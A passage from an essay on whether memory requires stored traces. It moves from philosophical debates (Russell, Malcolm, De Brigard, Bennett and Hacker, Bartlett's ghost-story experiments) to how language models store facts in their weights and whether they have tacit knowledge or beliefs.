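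Even here, an address doesn't correspond to one fact. If each word is one token, "Diana, Princess of Wales" and "Catherine, Princess of Wales" lead to the same entries at "Wales", and the rest of the network has to distinguish the two women. Unrelated phrases can also share parts of an entry, because there are far more possible phrases than places in the table. And the entry for "Space Needle" is the same whatever words follow it, so it can't explain why the model gives a city rather than a number.

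In other designs, researchers can check each slot's contents, but the answer still comes from several slots together. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a model that writes what it is reading into explicit memory slots. When asked for a six-digit number from a long text, the model drew on 16 slots in two layers for each part of the answer. Some slots held the wrong token, but the combined result was the right number. The test used text the model had just read, not facts from training, but it shows that a memory with separate slots can work in a distributed way.

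Boglioni and colleagues' models show most clearly how much can remain unexplained even when a fact's location is known. The researchers decided in advance which weights could store each person's details during training, but the trained models still struggled to give those details when asked. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about 150 of the people, changing only the last two layers, which they had kept free of the stored details. Afterwards the models could answer questions about many of the others. Their details were already in the known weights, and changing other weights made them available.

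## Are memory traces needed to explain remembering?

Neuroscientists disagree about what an engram is, but most accept that a person who remembers something has retained something. Several 20th-century philosophers doubted this. They allowed that experience might change the brain, but asked whether an explanation of remembering has to mention any such change. Their dispute is mostly about episodic memory, a person's memory of events they have experienced, although some of the arguments also apply to memory of facts.

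### A cause with nothing in between

In 1921, the philosopher Bertrand Russell considered someone who smells peat smoke and recalls an earlier occasion when they smelled it. The smell alone can't be the cause, because it would not bring back that occasion for someone who hadn't been there. Most people would say the earlier experience changed the brain, and the changed brain and the smell together produce the recollection. Russell pointed out that nobody had observed this change. If we go only by what people had observed, the past experience and the present smell together cause the recollection, with nothing in between. He called this mnemic causation. He thought a person's ability to say that Paris is the capital of France depended on past experience in the same way.

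A past event no longer exists, so it seems unable to cause anything now. Bernecker (2001) explains that philosophers posit memory traces because they assume that an unbroken series of events must connect any two mental events that happen at different times. Russell thought this assumption came from an outdated idea of causes. In his view, scientists find only regular sequences of events, and we can't rule out in advance that such a sequence has a gap.

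Russell considered mnemic causation possible but not likely. His working hypothesis was that experience affects later behaviour by changing the brain, but he found the evidence inconclusive. Brain damage can destroy memories, which shows that remembering requires a suitable brain, but not that a suitable brain is enough without the past event. He thought that to prove this, researchers would have to see differences between the brain of someone who can recall New York and the brain of someone who has never been there. The experiments in which mice froze when light was shone on labelled cells come much closer to such proof than anything available in 1921. The matter is settled for language models, because past training affects a model's answers only through its weights.

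*The explanatory indispensability of memory traces* (De Brigard, 2020) quotes remarks from the 1940s in which Ludwig Wittgenstein went further than Russell. Wittgenstein imagines seeing a man again after many years, recognising him and remembering his name. He asks why this must have a cause in the nervous system, and why anything must have been stored there. He suggests that some psychological regularities may have no physiological counterpart, and says that if this upsets our idea of causality, it is time someone upset it. These remarks allow that traces may exist but challenge the assumption that they must. Wittgenstein also wrote that whatever an event leaves behind in the organism is not the memory. Many neuroscientists could agree, since a trace can lie dormant while the person isn't remembering the event.

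### The painter and the house

Norman Malcolm, a student of Wittgenstein's, claimed in 1963 that the way people talk about memory implies nothing about causes. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued against such views in their 1966 paper "Remembering". In their best-known example, a painter agrees to paint an imaginary landscape, and his parents recognise it as the view from a house where they lived many years ago. The painter recalls nothing of that time and believes he invented the scene. Martin and Deutscher conclude that he is remembering it without knowing, because the only reasonable explanation for the match is that he once saw the view.

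Not everyone agrees that the painter remembers. Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, describe Dorothea Debus's view that a memory is genuine only if the person is inclined to take it into account when judging what happened in the past. The painter isn't inclined to do this. But whether or not his state counts as memory, his having seen the view explains the picture better than coincidence does.

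Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, set out Martin and Deutscher's conditions for remembering an event such as a car accident. The person must have observed the accident and must now represent it with a certain accuracy. The observation must also have produced a memory trace, which is an intervening state or series of states that helps to produce the present representation.

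Michaelian and Robins explain why a causal connection without a trace would not be enough for remembering. Roger sees a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident. If he then makes up a story that happens to match the show, he is only imagining. But suppose he had told his friend Lane about the show before the accident, and Lane now tells him about it. Roger's experience helped cause what he can now say, because without it Lane would have had nothing to tell. Yet Roger has only relearned what happened. On Martin and Deutscher's account, he does not remember it because the causal chain runs through Lane instead of through a trace that the show left in Roger.

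For Martin and Deutscher, a state counts as a memory trace because of the role it plays between experience and recall, whether it is inside the body or outside it. They imagine creatures who receive a factory-made metal box at birth and can remember only while connected to it. The creatures don't consult the box, but with it they remember as people do. A student, on the other hand, might burn chemical formulae into his palm with a hot needle and feel the marks during an exam. The whole causal chain stays within his body, but he doesn't remember what he read in the chemistry book.

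According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory*, the causal analysis of remembering has the surprising consequence that the everyday concept of memory already includes some kind of trace. Hoerl, in the encyclopedia entry *Causal Theories of Memory*, warns that the more a theory assumes about the body, the less plausible it becomes as an analysis of the everyday concept. People can understand what remembering is without any beliefs about physiology, just as they can understand what a telephone call is without knowing how telephones work.

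Some philosophers therefore leave traces out and describe remembering as keeping an ability to represent the past. Hoerl doubts that this works. A woman reads about her first kiss in an old diary. In one version, she learns about the kiss but doesn't remember it. In the other, reading about it brings the memory back. The diary is the same in both versions, so in the second something else must give her the ability to represent the kiss.

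### What Malcolm required of a trace

By 1977, when he published *Memory and Mind*, Malcolm accepted that remembering is a causal notion but still rejected traces. De Brigard takes from him three conditions that something must meet to be the trace of an experience:

- The causal condition: the experience causes the trace, and the trace causes the recollection.
- The retention condition: the trace keeps the content of the experience unchanged until the person recalls it.
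- The isomorphism condition: the trace has the same structure as what the person remembers, as the groove of a record matches the music.

Malcolm argued that one can accept the causal condition, that experiences cause memories, without accepting traces. Suppose you tell a friend that a boat capsized last week. She asks how you know, and you say, "Because I saw it." This is a causal explanation, but it implies nothing about a process that continued from last week until now. If your friend asked whether you were certain that such a process had occurred, the question would seem strange and irrelevant. Malcolm thought people believe in traces because they abhor the idea of a cause acting across a gap in time.

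De Brigard stresses that this is a claim about explanation. Malcolm only needs to show that explanations that leave out traces are as good as those that include them, not that causes can act across such gaps. Malcolm is right about what "because I saw it" means. But most everyday explanations leave out the intermediate steps, and that is no reason to think a fuller explanation could do without them.

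### Why you remember and Mary does not

De Brigard begins by agreeing with much of what Malcolm says. If someone swallows cyanide and dies, a coroner can explain the death by citing the cyanide, and it would be odd to ask if he is sure a causal process connected the two. In the same way, seeing the boat capsize may be enough to explain why you remember it.

Suppose a second person also swallowed cyanide but survived, with pink skin and shortness of breath. The cyanide can't explain why only one of them died, because both took it. To explain that, we have to cite some difference in what happened next. Perhaps the survivor's blood contained enough of a form of vitamin B12 to bind much of the poison.

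De Brigard applies this to the example of the capsized boat. Mary stood beside you and watched it capsize, and her eyesight is as good as yours, but only you remember it. Having seen the boat can't explain this difference. Mary may not have been paying attention, or she may have seen so many boats capsize that she can't recall this one. Someone may have given her a drug that causes amnesia, or she may have suffered brain damage since. De Brigard thinks any such explanation refers to a process between the event and the recollection. His argument has the same form as Lipton's test for contrastive questions.

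The same applies when Mary remembers a detail you don't, such as a red fender on the boat's starboard side, or when a student fails a test after a bad night and passes it after a good one. De Brigard therefore amends Martin and Deutscher's theory. In his version, the experience and a trace of it together cause the recollection.

Not all of his examples support this. If Mary wasn't paying attention, her experience was already different from yours. If the student passes after a good night's sleep, he may have retained what he learned all along, and only his ability to retrieve it may have changed. The argument is stronger when something happens after the event, as when Mary takes the drug after the boat has capsized.

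A follower of Russell could still reply that his laws can include any number of past events. For example, seeing a boat capsize, and not taking such a drug afterwards, could together cause a person to recall the boat when asked about it. This would explain the difference between you and Mary without any lasting state. But the list of relevant events would have no natural end. It would have to include drugs, injuries, diseases and electric shocks, which have little in common apart from their effects on the brain. A trace explains why these events affect memory, and researchers can try to change it directly. This is a better reason to accept traces than the contrast with Mary alone.

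### Interventions and levels

De Brigard bases the rest of his case on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation. For Woodward, a cause is something we could in principle use to control its effect, so an explanation should include what would have happened if things had been different. For example, doctors can save someone who has swallowed cyanide by giving them nitrites, which make the blood form a compound that binds the poison. Because treatment after the poisoning can prevent death, the process it acts on must be among the causes of death. Likewise, if an intervention after the boat capsized could determine whether a person remembers the capsizing, that intervention must act on an intermediate cause of remembering.

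De Brigard draws on the philosopher of science Carl Craver to say what this cause might be. Craver defines a mechanism as a set of parts whose organised activities regularly produce some change, and he thinks brain mechanisms have several levels. In spatial memory, the top level is an animal finding its way through a maze. One level down, its hippocampus forms a map of the surroundings. Below that, individual neurons fire, and the bottom level consists of molecules such as NMDA receptors, proteins through which neurons respond to chemical signals.

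Craver counts something as part of a mechanism if changing it changes what the whole mechanism does, and changing what the mechanism does changes the part. For example, removing NMDA receptors from one region of a rat's hippocampus prevents the rat from forming spatial maps. Conversely, changing the rat's behaviour can affect how connections between neurons in that region strengthen.

De Brigard considers a memory trace a mechanism of this kind, and he cites evidence from several levels. In 1963, researchers impaired mice's memory of what they had just learned by injecting them with a drug that blocks protein production. In 2004, magnetic stimulation of part of the left frontal lobe improved people's memory for words. People with damage to the visual cortex may have trouble remembering what past events looked like but still remember names.

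Most of this evidence is about memory in general. The drug experiment shows that lasting memories require new proteins, but it doesn't identify the trace of any particular event. De Brigard accepts that neuroscientists are far from identifying such a trace. He proposes that researchers find a brain region that is active while people learn a face, then disrupt it when those people try to remember having seen that face. If the people can't remember, he would count the region as part of the trace. But a region that people need for recognising any face would also pass this test. A better experiment would test whether disrupting the region impairs memory of that face but not of others.

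De Brigard also answers three objections. One is that an unnoticed background factor might produce the same result by another route, leading researchers to draw the wrong conclusion from an intervention. He replies that such cases are difficult for almost every theory of causation, and that researchers who suspect a background factor can test it by intervening on it too.

Someone might also say that Malcolm was discussing only successful remembering, so Mary's failure is irrelevant. De Brigard asks what counts as success. Al remembers that the boat capsized and that the tip of its bow was red, but not which way it turned over. Bea remembers the red tip but wrongly says that the boat turned to port. Cory correctly says starboard but thinks the tip was purple. Only Al makes no mistake, but in some ways the other two remember more. De Brigard concludes that people don't have separate concepts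 of successful and unsuccessful remembering. There could still be clear successes even if the boundary is blurred, and Malcolm could limit his claim to those. But his account would then not explain why people forget, misremember or recall only part of what they saw.

The remaining objection is that many influences on memory are psychological. Distraction during an event impairs memory of it, and misleading information afterwards can distort it. De Brigard replies that if a trace is a mechanism with several levels, these influences must also change something in the brain. That is plausible, but it assumes that psychological regularities have physiological counterparts, an assumption Wittgenstein had questioned.

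### One trace for each memory?

If De Brigard is right, something must connect the experience to the recollection. This supports Malcolm's causal condition but not the other two. It doesn't show that the connection is in one place, since a mechanism with several levels can extend over much of the brain. It also doesn't answer the old objection that a trace needs a reader.

Bensusan (2025), in *When remembering gets it wrong*, argues that the notion of a trace is too vague if a trace need not retain content or resemble the event. He instead explains the difference between two witnesses by saying that what a person recalls depends on several retained records and on whatever has been added since, including the circumstances of recall. One witness may have seen the event repeated many times afterwards, or the two may draw on different records. No single element has to last from the event to the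 recollection. But Bensusan's records can include patterns in the brain, so his account still requires people to retain something. He and De Brigard therefore disagree about whether each recollection depends on one trace.

De Brigard discusses a problem that the philosopher Sarah Robins has raised for the retention condition. Brain tissue changes constantly, so it is unclear how it could preserve stable content, or how intervening on it could affect that content predictably. De Brigard agrees that this should make philosophers reconsider both retention and isomorphism.

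In the four-number associative memory described earlier, one fact survived an edit that changed two of the weights it depended on. If brains work similarly, a memory could stay the same while individual connections change. Its trace would then be a pattern that many different states of the tissue can share, and nobody could identify it just by pointing to particular cells.

Overlapping traces create a further difficulty. Michaelian and Robins explain that Martin and Deutscher need each trace to be a distinct state with its own content. Otherwise we couldn't say whether Roger's account comes from the magic show or from Lane. But many philosophers now think traces are distributed, each spread over many connections that also serve other memories. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, reports the critics' point that several past experiences can shape a single trace. Robins has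 argued that the causal theory can't accept distributed traces, because they don't preserve the causal history of each memory.

Sutton and O'Brien disagree in *Distributed traces and the causal theory of constructive memory*. They think a distributed trace can still have content, and that the causal theory can allow for this. If necessary, they would drop the requirement that a separate causal chain connect each experience to its recollection.

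The associative memory suggests that whether memories have separate causes depends largely on how similar their cues are. When the keys are perpendicular, editing one fact leaves the other intact, so each answer has its own cause by Woodward's standard, even though no weight stores only one fact. When the keys overlap, a simple edit to one fact also disturbs the other, and their histories are no longer separate. A person's memories of many dinners at the same restaurant are probably more like the facts with overlapping keys.

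### Remembering as construction

Psychology poses another challenge to the causal theory. Many psychologists now think that people construct memories as they recall them instead of replaying a recording. Sutton and Windhorst cite research in which people distorted their past to fit their current view of themselves, or exaggerated how much they had changed when they wanted to see improvement. Sutton and Windhorst think people construct accurate memories just as they construct false ones.

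Sutton and Windhorst give the example of a witness who sees a car crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue. Someone tells the witness the right colour, and later the witness remembers a green car. The first memory was inaccurate but had the right causal history, while the later one is accurate but has the wrong history, because its colour comes from what the witness heard. They think that Martin and Deutscher may therefore have to stop requiring either accuracy or an unbroken causal chain. They also doubt that each experience leaves its own trace.

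A theory can treat remembering as constructive and still include traces. Robins (2012), in *The Constructive Trace Theory of Memory*, defines a trace as a capacity to produce representations in response to a cue. The person creates the representation at the time of recall, and the result depends on the trace, the cue and the circumstances. This counts as remembering only if the representation is accurate and the trace comes from the event represented. On this definition, a person can remember an event without storing anything that looks like it.

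Martin and Deutscher held that remembering an event requires a causal connection to one's experience of it. Michaelian's simulation theory drops this requirement and treats remembering as a reliable form of imagining. But Michaelian still thinks that remembering uses stored traces, and he has argued that they are needed to explain forgetting.

Without any trace of an event, a person could recall it only from general knowledge or from what other people said. That might be enough for details that most capsizing boats share. It wouldn't explain why Mary correctly recalls a red fender on the starboard side when you don't, if you both know equally much about boats and nobody has told her about the fender. Unless she guessed, the event must have left something in her that it didn't leave in you, or that you can't now retrieve.

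## What do storage accounts leave out about the one who remembers?

Suppose that seeing the boat capsize did leave a lasting change in Mary. Some philosophers and psychologists think that explaining her recollection by that change alone leaves out Mary herself. Some of them argue that a trace is a record only for someone who can read it. Others think it is a mistake to say that any part of Mary remembers. Still others point out that what she recalls depends on what she is trying to do. These objections often appear together but need different replies, and most give no reason to doubt that traces exist.

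### Footprints and trackers

A tracker who knows what hooves do to snow can tell from a hollow that a deer passed, but nothing in the snow itself refers to the past. Krell (1990), in *Of Memory, Reminiscence, and Writing*, uses footprints to present a classic criticism of the engram. He credits this criticism to the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, the psychiatrist Erwin Straus and the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. The print has to vanish so that the surface can take new marks, yet return when the tracker wants to read it. Krell adds that this problem arises with the very first mark, before any others accumulate. Straus rejected traces altogether. He thought that people experience time in a way that no physical event can account for.

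Tallis (2017), in *The Elusiveness of Memory*, sets out the argument, drawing on a paper by the philosopher Stephen Braude. Suppose you remember a friend's smile from last week. The trace it left in your brain does not look like a smile. It might share some structure with one, but things resemble each other only in certain respects. A red square can stand for a brown square if shape matters, but not if colour does, and nothing in the red square settles which one matters. So someone has to take the trace as standing for that smile on that day, and to do so they would already have to remember the smile.

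If the one who remembers is a reader inside the head, that reader needs a memory too. If that memory also consists of traces, it needs another reader, and so on without end. Some theories did include such a reader. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 17th-century scientist Robert Hooke thought that ideas lay on coils in the brain, each in its own place, until an inner agent extracted them.

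A trace theory without an inner reader faces a dilemma. If the person picks the right trace, like someone reaching for a bird in Socrates' aviary, they must already know what happened, which is what the theory was meant to explain. The theorist could instead say that nobody checks the trace against the past, but critics reply that people would then have no guarantee that anything they seem to remember took place.

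### A tune in a minor key

In 1978, the philosopher H. A. Bursen made a related argument about how someone hums a familiar tune correctly. Bursen allowed that only a trace theory offers a plausible mechanical explanation, in which something retained from earlier hearings guides the humming from note to note. A mechanism that produced "The Star-Spangled Banner" with nothing to guide it would be magic. But people can also call a tune to mind in an altered form, such as more slowly or in a minor key, even if they have never heard it that way. A trace of the original can't guide each step of a version that differs from it, so Bursen concluded that trace theory also needs a magical mechanism to produce the altered tune.

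His example works well against traces that resemble recordings, but not against all traces. If we number notes by semitones, with middle C as 60, the anthem begins 67, 64, 60, 64, 67, 72 in C major. An electronic keyboard with a transpose button can play it in D major by adding 2 to each number, which gives 69, 66, 62, 66, 69, 74, though no part of the keyboard understands music. Lowering each E by one semitone turns the original notes into C minor: 67, 63, 60, 63, 67, 72. Rules like these also work for tunes that nobody has transposed before.

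Bursen is still right that the stored tune alone does not explain the minor version. The explanation must also include the rule and whatever led the person to apply it, such as a wish to hear how the anthem would sound at a funeral.

### Using a trace without reading it

The usual reply to the regress is that a trace can have an effect without anything reading it. After measles, a person keeps immune cells that respond quickly if the virus returns, though no cell reads this lasting change as a record of the infection. The associative memory described earlier also returns its stored values by multiplication alone, without an agent to look them up. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued more generally that a theory may begin with intelligent inner agents if it then replaces them with simpler and simpler ones, until a machine could do the work of each remaining part.

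On this reply, nobody compares traces with the past, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trace theorists should agree. People can be sure of a memory and still be wrong, so a theory of memory only has to show how past events contribute to present recollections, not guarantee that those recollections are accurate.

The reply does not resolve everything that puzzles Tallis. He notes that someone who remembers a smile is aware of the smile and of having seen it before. Immune cells respond to measles without representing the earlier infection as past. A mechanism that uses traces without reading them could explain why a name comes to mind, or why someone can say that Paris is the capital of France. It is much harder to see how it could explain why a person takes an image to be of something she saw last week. The demand for a reader is therefore a bigger problem for accounts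 of episodic memory than for accounts of factual memory.

Tallis calls it incoherent to say that memories are traces, but his objection leaves room for lasting changes in the brain. He accepts that remembering depends on the brain and that damage in one place can destroy a particular aspect of memory. Some neuroscientists take a similar position. Wolpaw (2002), in *Memory in Neuroscience*, rejects the concept of memory as information stored in the brain. He defines a memory instead as a sequence of events that connects an earlier experience to present behaviour, and some of these events have to last long enough to span the time between the two.

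Other critics question whether the brain stores memories at all. Trumbull, in *Memory is not stored in the brain*, argues that neuroscientists have only found correlations between brain activity and reports of remembering. She compares this to the correlation between a piano and a sonata, which doesn't prove that the sonata is stored in the piano. This may be a fair warning about brain scans, but it doesn't apply to the experiments in which researchers killed or activated particular cells in mice.

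Heil (1978) argues in *Traces of Things Past* that trace theories, which psychologists take to be hypotheses about how memory works, are philosophical theories. He has a point about the general claim that every memory must have a trace, which people believed long before they had evidence for it. But the claim that a mouse's fear of a tone depends on certain neurons in its amygdala is an ordinary hypothesis, because killing those neurons might have left the fear unchanged.

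### The person and the part

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Bennett and the philosopher Hacker object to sentences such as "the brain remembers". Their objection does not depend on how memory traces work. They argue that people and other animals see, think and remember, and that it is a mistake to credit the brain, which is only part of an animal, with something only the whole animal can do. They call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. In their view, such sentences are senseless rather than false, like the phrase "east of the North Pole", so no experiment could confirm or refute them.

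Many neuroscientists say that describing the brain as perceiving or remembering is just a manner of speaking. Bennett and Hacker reply that neuroscientists use such descriptions to explain a person's ability to perceive or remember. This is like explaining how a clock tells the time by saying that one of its wheels knows what time it is.

Bennett and Hacker also apply the charge to storage. They think it is a conceptual error to say that the brain can store memories as the strength of connections between neurons, and they list Bennett himself among the neuroscientists who have made it. They regard knowledge as akin to an ability, and they distinguish possessing knowledge from containing it, as a library does without knowing anything. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes the biologist J. Z. Young, who compared knowledge in the brain to knowledge recorded in books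 or computers. That comparison fails if knowing something is different from containing it. The sociologist Jeff Coulter also starts from the whole person in *On "traces", "engrams" and memory models* (1983), where he describes human beings as linked to their past by their capacities for memory.

The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates what a description of the brain can leave out. When someone signs their name, they may be writing a cheque, giving an autograph, witnessing a will or certifying a death. The same neurons may fire each time, but the person has done something different. Similarly, Mary may say "The boat had a red fender" when giving evidence or performing in a play. Her brain activity probably differs between the two, since she knows which she is doing. But whatever happens in her brain, her words are evidence only if there is a court to hear them.

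This criticism is compatible with lasting changes in the brain. Bennett and Hacker think neuroscientists should look for the neural conditions that make remembering possible, and most findings can be restated in terms they would accept. Instead of saying that certain cells stored a mouse's fear of a tone, one can say that the mouse largely stopped fearing the tone after researchers killed those cells. The experiment supports the second statement at least as well as the first.

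Dennett thinks such rewording is unnecessary, because parts of a brain can do something enough like deciding or remembering for the same word to be useful. Bennett and Hacker accept that scientists can give a word a new use, but they object to drawing conclusions from the new use that only the old one would justify. Checking for such conclusions seems a better test than asking whether the word can apply to a part at all. Engineers speak of a computer's memory without inferring that the computer has feelings about its past. But someone who says that labelled cells contain a mouse's memory of a chamber may go on to infer that the mouse pictures the chamber when light activates the cells, though its freezing is poor evidence for that.

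The physiologist Denis Noble, who wrote forewords to both editions of the book, proposes another test for claims that use a word in a new way, which is to state the opposite claim and ask whether any experiment could decide between the two. Experiments can easily decide between opposing claims about which cells a memory depends on, but they may not be able to decide whether a brain contains memories or just makes remembering possible.

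Noble thinks that living things need explanations at several levels. In the 1960s he simulated the electrical activity of heart cells from the behaviour of their ion channels, so he had an unusually detailed account of the parts. Yet in the foreword to the 2022 edition of Bennett and Hacker, he writes that it makes no sense to say that the heart's molecules have the function of pumping blood, and that only the circulatory system as a whole has that function. He also imagines watching every molecule in his own brain while he thinks about the square root of minus one. He says he would have no idea how to interpret what he saw, and neuroscientists could learn what he was thinking only if he told them.

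They could perhaps learn to interpret such activity by comparing many recordings with what people reported. They would still rely on the reports, so discovery would start with the person. But this gives no reason to choose between the two kinds of explanation. Changes in Mary's brain help explain how she can recall the fender, while her reasons help explain why she mentions it.

### A ghost story retold

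The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett based his criticism of storage on experiments. According to Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, Bartlett thought that Ebbinghaus had lost what he wanted to study by trying to isolate it. Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, such as SEH and RUP, to keep meaning from affecting his measurements. Bartlett argued that people normally remember with the help of earlier experience, among other people, and because something interests them. He also doubted that anyone could remove meaning from material that a person has to respond to.

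Bartlett's best-known experiment appears in *Remembering* (1932). He had people in Cambridge read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale, twice. In the story, two young men go to a river to hunt seals. Warriors in a canoe ask them to join a raid, and one of the men goes. During the fighting he hears the warriors say he is wounded, but he feels no pain and decides they are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies. Participants wrote the story down from memory about 15 minutes after reading it, and again after intervals ranging from hours to years.

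Accurate recall was rare. The general form of a person's first version tended to persist, but details disappeared or became more familiar. Canoes turned into boats, and seal hunting into fishing. Many people dropped the ghosts or found an ordinary explanation for them. One man tried again after more than six years. He began with scattered items, including two brothers, a canoe and something black from a mouth. From these he worked out a tale about a pilgrimage connected with a totem and family duty, though the original contains no pilgrimage or totem.

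Bartlett called this an "effort after meaning", in which people try to connect what is in front of them with something they already have. He had also seen it in perception. When he showed people a design for a quarter of a second or less, someone who called it a pick-axe drew it with pointed prongs, and someone who called it a turf-cutter drew it with a rounded blade. In his theory, a person recalling a story starts from an overall attitude to it, such as surprise or doubt, and usually one detail that stands out. The rest is "an imaginative reconstruction" and is hardly ever exact.

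### Knowledge or purpose?

Bartlett reported individual cases without statistics, and for decades nobody managed to replicate his finding that the same person's errors increase from test to test. Bergman and Roediger (1999) followed his procedure closely in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, testing people after 15 minutes, a week and six months, and found that distortions did increase.

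Retelling a story does not by itself cause the decline. In 1913, Ballard found that people recalled more of a poem when he tested them repeatedly. Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, attribute the difference mainly to timing, since recall tends to improve when tests are close together and decline when they are far apart. The material and the audience may also matter. *Bartlett revisited* reports that people's recall of word lists stayed constant when they repeated the lists themselves, but declined markedly when each person passed the words on to the next.

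A more serious problem is that the experiment reveals little about purposes, because Bartlett varied how long ago people had read the story, not what they were trying to do when they recalled it. The change from canoes to boats shows the influence of what people already know. A storage account can explain this by adding that the trace of the story interacts with everything else the person has retained. Bartlett would not have liked that explanation. As Wagoner notes in *The Constructive Mind*, psychologists now often use Bartlett's term "schema" for a structure in the head that stores information, which is the kind of idea he was trying to overcome. But his results with the ghost story are compatible with a storage account.

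Experiments that change the task are better evidence about purposes. Wagoner describes a 1904 experiment in which Külpe and Bryan showed people cards with nonsense syllables that varied in colour, lettering and arrangement, and told them to remember one of these features. The participants did so easily but were oblivious to the other features. The task had an effect before anyone had to recall anything, so it probably changed what people retained, which any trace theorist can accept.

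Purpose may also affect memory at the time of recall. People who retold an urban legend about a vanishing hitchhiker to a strict audience recalled it better than those who retold it to a lenient one. This suggests that people recall more when more depends on it, but those with a strict audience may instead have paid more attention when they first heard the legend.

*Sociocultural mediators of remembering* reports what twenty people did as they worked in pairs to recall "The War of the Ghosts" after 15 minutes and again after a week. They questioned each other, gave way to each other and deduced what must have happened. Their versions changed in much the same ways as those of people working alone. Someone who deduces that a wounded man must have felt pain, for example, is reasoning from what they have retained rather than finding that fact in a store.

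### Purposes as causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a passage in which Bartlett allows that experience leaves traces but rejects the idea that they are complete from the start and lie somewhere until something excites them again. He speaks instead of "interest-determined, interest-carried traces", which change along with a person's interests. He therefore questions whether fixed traces are enough to explain recall.

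Many trace theorists agree that stored traces alone do not determine what a person recalls. The psychologist Endel Tulving studied how a trace and the present cue jointly produce a recollection. In Martin Conway's model of autobiographical memory, a person's current goals drive how they put together memories of their life, which are under pressure to be both coherent and accurate.

If goals affect recall, they are among its causes, and a fuller account of the mechanism can include them. Sutton and Windhorst take a similar view of Bartlett's schemas, describing them as grounded in neurons but embedded in a culture. To test cleanly whether goals affect recall, researchers could have two groups learn the same story under the same instructions, and only afterwards ask one group to amuse a friend with it and the other to testify about it. Neither group would know its task while learning, so any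 consistent difference in recall would have to come from the purpose and not from what they had first retained.

Bennett and Hacker would say this still leaves something out, because they think neuroscience can't replace explanations in terms of reasons, purposes and rules. Suppose an insurer asks Mary what equipment was on the boat, and she mentions the red fender. A sailing instructor asks her about the same afternoon, and she recalls the wind instead. What she has retained explains why she can answer both questions and you can't answer either. The questions, and her wish to be helpful, explain why she recalls the fender in one conversation and the wind in the other. A mechanistic explanation could include all of these as causes and predict both answers. It could predict a useless answer just as well, such as telling the insurer about the wind. Mary's reason for mentioning the fender also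 shows why her answer was sensible.

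## Does a language model have anything like a rememberer with purposes?

Mary has a past and her own reasons for mentioning the fender, whereas a language model that answers "Seattle" has only its weights and a prompt. Some objections to storage accounts therefore don't apply to the model. No inner reader has to interpret the weights. The weights also can't point to a past event, but this isn't a problem because a model that states where the Space Needle is doesn't present the fact as something it once experienced.

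Two objections are harder to set aside. Bennett and Hacker argue that only a whole creature remembers, which raises the question of whether a model is a whole of the right kind. Bartlett argued that people's interests shape what they recall, and a model's answers also vary with the task. There are three possible responses:

- There is no rememberer, so an account of the mechanism leaves nothing out.
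- There is no rememberer, so "recall" is only a figure of speech.
- The model as a whole has states enough like knowledge or aims for the question to be a real one.

An account of the whole mechanism may be complete, but an account of where facts are stored covers only part of it and can't explain why the same weights give two different answers.

Treating "recall" as a figure of speech changes little in practice. The word is harmful only if someone infers something false from it, such as that a model that recalls a fact in one format will recall it in every other.

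### Tacit knowledge

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) makes a modest version of the claim that models know things, placing tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A database that contains the statement "Paris is the capital of France" knows that fact explicitly. A system conforms to a rule if it behaves as the rule describes, whatever happens inside it. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils, but it has tacit knowledge of a rule only if the rule describes a structure that produces its behaviour.

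Budding takes three conditions for tacit knowledge from the philosopher Martin Davies, who proposed them in 1990:

- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs stand for something, as "Paris" stands for a city.
- Causal systematicity: if several pairs of inputs and outputs share a meaning, they also share a cause inside the network. One common factor is at work whenever a prompt asks where the Eiffel Tower is, and another whenever a prompt asks about the Brandenburg Gate.
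- Syntactic structure: inputs with a shared meaning have some property in common that engages the common factor.

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations fail the condition of syntactic structure. Such a network may represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so its representations of the two phrases need not share any property. Budding weakens the condition so that a network need only give similar inputs nearby vectors, as language models do. This is enough because nearby vectors tend to lead to similar processing.

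Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from the editing experiments by Meng and colleagues. Their edits also changed the answers to paraphrases and mostly left other facts unchanged, as one would expect if an edit had changed a common factor. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Hase and colleagues found that edits also work in places that causal tracing doesn't pick out.

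Another reason for caution is that an edit gives the new answers a common cause, because whatever it adds at "The Eiffel Tower" is available however the sentence continues. Elhelo and colleagues' results with different question formats suggest that the old answers may not have had a common cause.

This doesn't refute Budding, because Davies defined systematicity relative to a pattern. A model may have tacit knowledge of the tower's location relative to plain statements about the tower, but not relative to questions that start from the city. Anyone who attributes tacit knowledge to a model should therefore say which prompts that knowledge covers.

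Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge, since many philosophers think knowledge requires concepts and beliefs. Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge involve only inputs, outputs and the causes that connect them, so someone who thinks the mechanism fully explains recall can accept tacit knowledge as part of it.

### Can fixed weights contain beliefs?

Beckmann goes further and suggests that the associations in a model's weights may be standing beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar distinction between standing and active representations, but they also discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that poses a problem for Beckmann's suggestion. Helton holds that people believe something only if they can change their minds in response to strong evidence against it. A user who presents such evidence changes a model's activations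 but not its weights.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model may have active beliefs even if it lacks standing ones. If so, researchers who search the weights for stored facts are searching the part of the model that contains no beliefs. Further training can change the weights, but developers decide when.

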